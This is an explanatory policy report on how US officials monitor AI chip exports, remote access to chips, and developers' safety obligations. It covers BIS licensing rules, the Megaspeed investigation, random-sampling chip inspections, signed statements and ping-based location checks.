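# Monitoring whether recipients of AI computing power, access and permits meet their safety obligations

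## What do AI companies receive, and what do they owe in return?

Governments and AI companies attach safety conditions to things that AI developers want. A government licenses a shipment of advanced chips if the buyer agrees to guard them. A developer gives only approved partners access to a powerful model, and a state expects large developers that want to do business there to publish a safety plan. The recipient is the company, institution or person that gets the benefit. Its safety obligation is the test, safeguard, security measure or report required in return. Monitoring means finding out whether the recipient met that obligation.

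The recipient gets the benefit at once, but meeting the obligation costs money, can take months and happens mostly inside the company's own buildings and computers. Someone outside a data centre cannot see whether it screens its customers, for example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to give safety lower priority. It cites leading AI companies that fell short of commitments to invest in safety, rushed products out, or published safety frameworks with no commitments in them. (A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one triggers.) The paper gives only a few examples and relies on press reports from 2023 and 2024, so it is evidence that companies skip such steps but does not show how often they do.

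### Computing power, access and permits

A licensed chip shipment is the clearest example of computing power as a benefit. Until January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse any sale to China of Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of advanced chips, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on condition that the exporter certifies a list of facts about the chips and their buyer. The US government then approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in one quarter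 of 2026. By 17 November it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Access means the use of a model that its developer does not offer to everyone. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 but let only approved partners use it, citing safety and security. Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. The two companies used to choose the members themselves, but it is now less clear who decides. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes two unnamed people who said that the White House had begun to decide which companies get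 access. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

Permits, meaning permission to release a model or run a service, are the least settled of the three in the United States. The federal government has no formal licence for AI models, and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, expressly disclaims any power to create one, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The order provides for a voluntary framework under which the government may get access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Officials finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing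 AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That description is fair if developers feel unable to refuse, but it is hard to test while the text stays secret.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is the closest thing to a permit in American statute. A large developer must register with the state and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is deployed, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). None of the main duties requires an official to approve the model, so a developer that has made the required filings can deploy it.

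### Conditions before the benefit and conditions after it

A prior condition is an obligation the recipient must meet before it gets the benefit. A continuing condition is one it must meet while using the benefit, or by some date after the grant.

The H200 policy includes both conditions that BIS can check before export and conditions that depend on the buyer's later conduct. Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must choose and test a sample of the chips and certify that they perform as the exporter stated. BIS can enforce this easily, because the chips may not leave without the certificate. The buyer must also screen customers who use the chips remotely, and it may not give the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has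 them has the model. For these conditions, BIS receives only a description of the buyer's procedures and an assurance about its future conduct before export. Whether the buyer complies depends on what it does over the following months and years, in a facility on another continent.

Continuing conditions are harder to police than those checked beforehand, for three reasons. The agency has already granted what it could have withheld. No shipping or launch date forces anyone to check compliance. The usual tools are also better suited to checks made beforehand. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) finds that know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier asks who its customer is, who owns it and how it will use the product, work well for screening before export but cannot be used for monitoring afterwards.

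Legislators can make a continuing condition easier to monitor by dividing it into tasks with deadlines. New York requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. Officials can at least notice when a developer misses one. Under a rule BIS issued in November 2026, chips already in a foreign data centre can require a new licence if the operator starts renting them to Chinese-owned companies on a large scale, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule closes a gap in the law, but someone still has to find out that the use has changed.

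### Five ways to fall short

Recipients fail in different ways, and the evidence differs with the failure.

Skipping a required step is easiest to catch when the step should produce a public document. If a large developer launches a model in New York without publishing a report, anyone who reads its website can see that the report is missing. Skipping is much harder to catch when nobody outside the company knows that the duty applied. The New York act covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the developer itself calculates how much it used. National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which would presumably be among the first documents an investigator requested. If the company files nothing, the remaining evidence is indirect: chip purchases, cloud bills, electricity use, and what employees know.

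Partial compliance is harder to detect than skipping a step entirely, because the company has a real document to show. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether its model can help with biological weapons or hacking, but the developer runs only the hacking tests. Someone has to compare the plan with the results to find the omission, and if the plan was vague, the comparison won't reveal one. Test logs, budgets and staff lists may still show how little work was done, but these are internal records, and an outsider needs a legal power or an inside source to get them.

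A second source of evidence can expose a false report. Under BIS's H200 policy, the exporter states what the chip can do and the laboratory measures it. Claims about what a company ran on its chips are harder to cross-check. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running parts of the declared computation, interviewing staff separately to look for inconsistencies, and protecting whistleblowers. They consider it unclear how effective the interviews would be, since that depends on how well the people involved can lie.

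Diversion means passing an item, or the use of it, to a person or place the licence does not allow. Moving a chip leaves evidence in shipping papers and an empty rack slot, but if the owner rents out its computing time, the chip stays where the licence put it and the evidence is in customer accounts and payments. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes such rentals on a large scale. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest chip importers. Trade figures recorded this change but did not identify the users. BIS now maintains that its rules had prohibited such rentals since 2023, a reading the article treats with open disbelief. If BIS is right, some of these companies may have been in breach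 while thinking that the rentals were lawful.

Letting a safeguard lapse after approval probably leaves the least evidence of any breach. For example, a data centre might screen every customer for a year, then lose the two people who did the screening and not replace them. Its original filing was true when it was signed, and nothing contradicts it. An official might find a gap in dated records or notice the change on a second visit. Otherwise, the first evidence may be an accident or misuse. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, so officials learn of them quickly, but only after the safeguard has failed.

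### Who does the checking

No single body monitors all of these obligations. Licensing agencies such as BIS decide whether to grant the benefits and have the most control over them, but they are small for the job. In July 2026, Avellar described BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and doubted that the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully fix these problems.

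Market regulators supervise companies that offer or run models in their territory, whether or not the regulators have granted those companies anything. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. New York has set up an office within its Department of Financial Services, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new university centre will help that office review the safety frameworks that developers submit.

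Suppliers do much of the daily monitoring. The November export rule requires chip sellers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese-owned and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Sellers know their customers far better than a government office does, but they can lose a sale by asking too many questions.

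Auditors have less to gain from the answer, but there are still few of them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. Avellar notes that no system exists for accrediting outside auditors for chip exports.

Finally, developers police their own users. Anthropic decides whether a partner may use Mythos, and no one is better placed to see how the partner uses it. Anthropic must also register in New York and answer to the state for its own conduct, so it is both a monitor and a recipient with obligations.

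### Why regulators start with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI and several universities, makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. It compares computing power with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and with the finished model, and identifies four features that make computing power well suited to regulation. Outsiders can detect it, since training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that draws a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold it because chips are physical objects. Officials can count the chips, and very few firms make them.

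By the paper's figures on that last point, which are now out of date, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips that manufacturers produced for outside customers in 2020. TSMC still makes the H200.

A trained model is harder to control than chips. Anyone who has a copy can run it on a fairly small number of chips, pass it on, or lose it to a thief. Reuters reported in November 2026, according to Republic World, that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, but nobody could similarly count the copies of a model whose weights are public.

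Two units recur in the rules. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total number of FLOPs in a training run measures how much computation went into a model, and California and New York both set the threshold for their frontier-model laws at 10^26 operations. US export controls measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. TPP doesn't depend on what the owner runs on the chip. The H200 policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000.

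Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a list of who owns the hardware reveals little about who uses it, because developers do most of their work on chips rented from cloud companies. They note that the amount of computation is only a proxy for danger, because a small specialised model can be harmful and better algorithms steadily reduce the computation that a given ability requires. They add that controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. The contributors also disagree about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

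### Chip conditions and model conditions

Even chip controls that work perfectly do not address what most people mean by AI safety. BIS sets out nine certifications in the H200 policy. They cover the chips' specifications, supply for American customers, the volume going to China, military and weapons uses, customer screening, a list of remote users, the handling of model weights, physical security and a laboratory test. Some of these are commercial protections unrelated to safety. None requires the buyer to test the models it trains. The laboratory test measures the chips' processing power, memory and connection speed.

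Under the New York act, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic-risk assessment, mitigations, deployment decisions, outside evaluation, the security of model weights and incident response, but it need not cover where the developer got its chips. The conditions on models still overlap with those on chips in two ways. Both try to keep model weights out of the wrong hands, and the computing threshold uses an amount of computation to decide whose models need scrutiny.

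Chip conditions mostly concern who gets the hardware and how they guard it, while model conditions concern testing and safeguards. An inspector could confirm that every licensed H200 is secure and in its proper place, and that the customer list is complete, and still not know whether anyone had tested the model running on the chips. A government could in principle supply chips only to companies that test their models. To enforce that, it would have to know which models the chips had trained, and Baker and colleagues judge that the technical methods for establishing this can probably still be circumvented.

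## How do officials learn who uses exported AI chips?

US officials learn about the users of exported chips mostly from the companies that sell and host the chips. The exporter asks the buyer about its customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives the answers with the licence application. Both companies earn money if the sale goes through, so BIS needs another source to find out if either has been careless or dishonest.

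### From application to follow-up

A company that wants to sell H200-class chips to China applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence and submits nine certifications. One lists the remote customers the buyer intends to serve that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Under the terms BIS set in January, the exporter gets these names from the buyer or someone else involved in the sale, so BIS receives them second-hand. If a Chinese company rents the chips through a firm in another country and hides its ownership, its name will be missing unless the buyer discovers the connection and reports it. The rule sets no date for updating the list, although BIS can add reporting conditions to an individual licence.

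Officials in Washington cannot easily check the exporter's statements about physical security at the buyer's site or about military and weapons uses. Compliance with the cap on volume is easier to check, but it doesn't show who uses the chips. For each chip model, the combined computing power, measured in TPP, sold to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received since the model went on sale. Every H200 has the same rating, so BIS can count chips. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s by the date of the application, buyers in China and Macau could have up to 200,000. BIS can compare the exporter's figure for China with customs records, but the American figure comes from the exporter's own books.

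The laboratory that tests each shipment earns a fee, which gives it a reason to keep exporters happy. BIS bars laboratories with any other financial stake in the deal, and it can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time. After a revocation, an exporter that relied on that laboratory loses case-by-case review until it names another.

After the chips leave, the exporter keeps its records for five years, and BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. These could include an end-use check, in which officials visit or inquire to confirm that the goods are at the licensed location and used as the licence allows. The rule sets neither a minimum number of checks nor a timetable. BIS expected the policy to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork for applicants in total, or about 17 minutes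 per application. That is too little time to examine a foreign data centre's customer screening. The estimate presumably covers only the form, but it suggests that the application itself requires little investigation.

Nvidia has stopped shipping these chips to China. Buyers must still meet the conditions on the chips they already have. But unless sales resume, BIS can no longer threaten to withhold the next shipment.

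The January policy covers only chips going from the United States to users inside China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that in May BIS confirmed that such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they operate. A Chinese company could avoid needing a licence by renting chips in someone else's data centre.

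### Counting the chips a customer rents

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those rentals in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule follows Executive Order 14434 in using "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence. Despite the term, it covers chips that have been in ordinary use for years. It targets companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran ("restricted companies" below).

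A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Only the capacity available to restricted companies counts, so a huge data centre with a few small Chinese customers can stay below the threshold.

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B200 reaches the threshold with 334 chips, by National Law Review's calculation, so five racks of 72 chips each are enough.

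TPP measures how fast the chips can work, so the trigger does not depend on how long a customer uses them. A customer running 758 H100s for a year at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers would perform roughly 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount at which California and New York start to regulate a developer. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than the leading AI companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is loose, because the older allowance counted chips shipped to one customer in a year and the new trigger counts capacity that restricted companies can use.

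An operator cannot stay under the trigger by splitting 800 H100s evenly between two buildings and running them together, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that a physical or digital network joins into a single pool. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, it would have 3,500 chips without any operator seeing the total, and each operator would appear to be under the trigger as long as nobody linked the sites.

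The seller also has to consider more than the company that signs the rental contract. A customer with no Chinese owner still counts if it trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or supplies it with models. A Singaporean firm that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese client can therefore bring the data centre under the rule. If read literally, the wording could also cover an ordinary developer whose model has one Chinese client. Sellers must find out whether the data centre has checked who owns or controls its customers, directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review, BIS included control to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

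A rule that depends on what the seller knows could encourage sellers not to ask. US export law already treats awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable as knowledge of it. Under the November rule, BIS also presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses or is unable to describe its customer checks, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore tells clients that diligence is essential. The presumption works poorly against a data centre that supplies a false customer list, because a seller without access to the data centre's accounts may have no reason to doubt the list.

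### What BIS hears after the sale

An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient that any later change to a restricted use will need BIS's approval, according to National Law Review (2026). The warning makes it harder for the recipient to claim it didn't know the rule. BIS can also write to individual companies to tell them that a particular customer or destination requires a licence, which lets it act on intelligence before it can bring a case.

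Data centres that were already renting to restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence or face export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period. The deadline also helps BIS find out who is renting to whom, since operators must disclose their business when they apply, although those with the most to hide have little reason to do so.

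BIS will get more regular information about advanced chips sent to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports of these chips to those countries now need a licence whatever their use. (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, probably because the rule restored older licence requirements for a wider group of countries.) Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement, but their suppliers must report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Each report lists the companies in the transaction and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date.

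BIS can use these reports to build a monthly record of which American-owned data centres have received which chips. It could then compare that record with an inspector's count on site. The reports don't appear to have to name everyone who later rents the chips, so BIS could receive complete reports and still not know who uses the chips.

An operator may rent chips to a restricted company without a licence if the chips run only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The same chips could also train a general-purpose model, so BIS has to trust the report or find a way to check what the chips are computing.

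The new requirement does not apply to chips rented in American data centres, even when the renter is a Chinese company. National Law Review observes that those chips have never been exported.

### Does BIS have power over rented computing?

Export law covers goods, software and technology that someone ships or transfers. When a Chinese company logs in to a computer in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not an export to the user and so fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale contrasts this advice with the November rule and adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such access. The bill has not become law. If BIS needed that bill to regulate remote access, at least part of the November rule goes beyond what Congress has allowed.

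BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. The regulations already require permission for some transfers within a foreign country, and a transfer includes a change in an item's use or user. BIS's main legal argument is that a data centre makes such a transfer when it switches its chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even if the chips don't move.

The argument is strongest when a seller ships chips knowing that a data centre will rent them to a restricted company. That sale is clearly an export, and BIS has long controlled exports according to their end use. The argument is weaker when an operator bought its chips lawfully years ago and now takes on a Chinese customer, because BIS then has to treat the new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

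It is even harder to accept BIS's claim that its rules have covered such rentals since 2023 when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. In May 2025, BIS described training AI for Chinese companies in such data centres as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). That would be an odd way to describe something already prohibited, although the guidance also covered smaller rentals. BIS advises anyone in breach to come forward voluntarily, but companies that relied on its earlier advice have good reason to contest penalties and little reason to volunteer information about their customers.

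### Approving the data centre

The November rule also abolished a scheme that largely avoided this legal problem, because data-centre operators accepted its conditions in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the scheme in October 2024 through its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Once BIS had approved a data centre as a "validated end user", American suppliers could ship listed chips to it under one standing authorisation. They no longer needed a licence for each order, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded* explains.

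In return, the operator took on security, reporting and inspection duties. Applicants could expect detailed questions about their customers, security measures and how they would comply with the rules, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The government of the data centre's host country also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe there.

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS split the scheme into universal and national approvals. A universal approval let a company from the United States or a close ally build data centres in most of the world, while a national approval covered particular locations up to a set size. A company with universal approval had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).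 It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. BIS could use the company's reports to check whether it met these limits without knowing what any customer was computing.

An operator has more to lose with a standing approval than with a single licence, because BIS can suspend the approval and cut off every future shipment if an inspector finds that customer screening has lapsed. However, one bad decision lets in many shipments before anyone checks again. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so the revised version is useful mainly as a design. A general programme for validated end users still exists, but the one written for data centres does not.

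### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, became a very large buyer of Nvidia hardware within two years of its founding, and Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Through its affiliates, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. If each chip and its share of the server cost as much as $60,000, 758 H100s would cost about $45 million, or 1% of that total. So Megaspeed could have crossed the new trigger by renting a tiny part of its capacity to Chinese customers.

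US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted chips to China. That could mean someone physically moved chips there without a licence, which has been illegal that whole time. It could also mean Chinese companies used chips in Malaysia or Thailand over the internet, which many lawyers thought was legal until November 2026.

A supplier would have had to check well beyond the name on the order to find Megaspeed's reported links to China. Megaspeed and its parent, Swiftdata, are both Singaporean companies. But Bloomberg described Megaspeed as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, and Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS records "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies. The Straits Times reports that a Singaporean company owned by the Chinese technology group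 Alibaba had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. These links don't prove diversion, but they should have led a careful supplier to ask who would use the chips.

Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites. A visitor can see that servers are in their racks but can't tell who is using them from another country without the operator's account records. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. Megaspeed had been buying for about two years by then. The timing suggests the request prompted Nvidia's decision, though Nvidia may have had other reasons.

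BIS took another 17 months to act publicly. On 23 November 2026 it added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, a public list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS will refuse those licences by default. Any supplier can check the Entity List. During the 17 months before the listing, Nvidia's own list bound only Nvidia, and other companies selling Nvidia servers could not have checked it.

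The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that both parties complained about the delay. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation, and Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client or had sold to shell companies. Nobody has yet established why the listing took so long. Before 23 November, the department had added no names to the list since October 2025, so the pause affected more than Megaspeed.

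In listing the companies, BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion or would become involved, but did not state that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny. The listing is therefore not a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. The Justice and Commerce departments likewise promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls.

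The scope of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told reporters that BIS had left out the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made products that contain American technology. The omission could have been serious because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that other rules already prohibit sending Megaspeed advanced AI chips, wherever they are made. BIS is probably right about those chips, because the November rule kept a provision that brings foreign-made advanced chips under US control. The missing footnote may matter more for less advanced equipment.

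Singapore is conducting its own inquiry into Megaspeed. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that it would continue and promised firm action if the company had broken the law (Fathima Zahra H, 2026, *Singapore probe into Nvidia-linked Megaspeed following US trade blacklist*). He has also said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls, although it does not want companies to use the country to evade them. Singapore's investigators can examine records and question staff locally, but they apply Singapore law, so they could clear Megaspeed without settling whether it broke an American rule.

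On 12 November Megaspeed said that it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and make a complete inventory of its processors. If the firm checks serial numbers against sales records, the inventory could show whether any chips have disappeared. Because Megaspeed is paying for the review, the inventory would be more convincing if BIS or Nvidia could choose which sites to recount. Investigators would still need the company's customer accounts and payment records to identify who has used the chips remotely since 2023, which even a perfect inventory would not show.

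### Banks, host governments and informants

Lenders have begun asking for information that chip suppliers often lack. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have asked data-centre clients in Southeast Asia who uses their chips and for proof that they comply with the new rule, according to The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии из-за новых ограничений США*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Lenders also froze work on a $480 million loan that would have paid for Nvidia chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A bank can repeat its questions throughout a loan, and it sees some of the payments a data centre receives from customers. But it is also protecting its own loans, so it may drop a doubtful client without telling BIS.

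Host governments can collect information that no exporter has. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use. If a data centre has declared thousands of chips but uses very little electricity, some of the chips may be idle or elsewhere. The figures would not identify remote users, and they would help BIS only if Malaysia shared them. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which may make governments more cooperative or more careful about what they disclose.

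BIS still has to read all these filings and follow up on the suspicious ones. Avellar describes the agency as short of money and dependent on old technology, which is worrying because the November rule adds licence applications from five countries and monthly reports to its work. The proposed Chip Security Act would add checks on where chips are, but a chip can be where its owner declared and still serve a customer the rules exclude.

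Data centre employees are the people most likely to know who uses the chips. An account manager may know which Chinese company is behind a Singaporean customer, and a technician may have seen someone remove servers from the racks. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. However, they would be paid only if the US Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a fine and collected it, which could take years and might fail against a foreign company with no assets in the United States. Employees abroad would also risk losing their jobs and, in some countries, being prosecuted for disclosing business secrets.

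## How can inspectors confirm where the chips are?

On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending AI servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). If the accusation is true, officials could have discovered that the paperwork was false by checking the chips themselves. There are three main ways to check where chips are. An inspector can visit and count them, the owner can sign a statement that they are all there, or a distant computer can measure how long each chip takes to answer a message.

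Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, warns in the same piece that such estimates are very uncertain, because researchers build them from the dozen or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. An Nvidia spokesperson played down the problem, putting the diversion in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), but court cases include only the smuggling that was caught.

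### Counting chips on site

An inspector can visit the site and check the serial numbers on the chips against a list. A visit can confirm that a chip is in a particular building, which a remote check usually can't. Avellar considers visits effective but so labour-intensive that officials should save them for high-risk exports. It would cost less for an auditor to direct an employee around the site by video call, but the owner could stage the scene or send AI-generated video.

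The inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. Suppose the owner has declared N chips, m of them are missing, and the inspector checks n chosen at random. The chance that any one of the chosen chips is present is 1 − m/N. The chance that all of them are present is roughly that number multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of finding at least one gap is about:

1 − (1 − m/N)^n

If 500 of 10,000 declared chips are missing, each check has a 95% chance of finding the chip in place. After 59 checks, the inspector has about a 95% chance of having found at least one missing chip. If only 50 chips are missing, it takes about 600 checks to reach the same 95%. These figures ignore the fact that an inspector won't check the same chip twice, and allowing for that reduces the 600 to about 580. The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the share of chips missing. The size of the site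 hardly matters, so 59 checks would also be enough for 100,000 chips if 5% of them were missing.

Random checks detect large diversions more reliably than small ones. If a single chip is missing from 10,000, an inspector must check 9,500 to have a 95% chance of noticing. If a smuggler took 750 chips from one site of that size, about 40 checks would probably reveal the loss. Taking 50 from each of 15 such sites would be much safer for the smuggler, because an inspector would need to make about 600 checks at each site to be equally confident about that site.

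These figures assume that the inspector chooses chips at random from a complete list. If the owner decides which hall to open, the inspector could check 600 chips there and learn nothing about the hall next door. The list should come from the seller's records, since an owner who received 10,000 chips and declares only 9,500 could pass a check of every declared chip.

Choosing chips for convenience can also make a sample less informative. AI servers often hold eight chips each, so an inspector might save time by opening eight servers and reading all 64 serial numbers. But if the owner has sold whole servers, those 64 readings amount to only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, the chance of detecting this drops from about 95% to 34%.

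Inspectors must also arrive without warning. With a week's notice, an owner could borrow chips from another site or bring back the missing ones, then send them away again after the visit. Inspectors can make borrowing harder by visiting related sites on the same day. But foreign inspectors will often need the host government's consent, and news of the visit could leak while they arrange it.

Finally, the inspector has to know that each chip is the one on the list. An owner could copy serial numbers onto cheaper hardware and fill the racks with it. Checking more chips won't reveal this if inspectors only check the labels. A chip that can prove its identity electronically is much harder to replace with a fake, so a visiting inspector might use the same digital signature that a remote location check uses.

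### Taking the owner's word

A signed statement costs far less than a visit and can cover every chip the owner has. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a draft of the Chip Security Act that the bill's main sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered to the House of Representatives. It would allow periodic signed statements that all chips are accounted for. Only a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable could sign. An American signer would also have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

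It makes sense for the signed statement to cover repair and disposal, because an owner could explain a missing chip by claiming it broke and was thrown away. But the signer may be mistaken or lying, and an official can't tell from the statement alone. The statement is more useful as a list from which an inspector draws a random sample of chips to check. It also commits the owner to a number, and the signer could face penalties under export law if a later visit shows that number was false.

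### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to limit how far away it can be. It works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
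4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The random number prevents the owner from recording an answer in advance, and the signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond and have to go to the chip and back, so each millisecond of total delay allows at most 100 km between server and chip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

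Whether 1,000 km is good enough depends on where the server is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away, because a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would be little use, because Guangzhou and much of southern China lie within 1,000 km of Hanoi. Inspectors can narrow the area by using several servers, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

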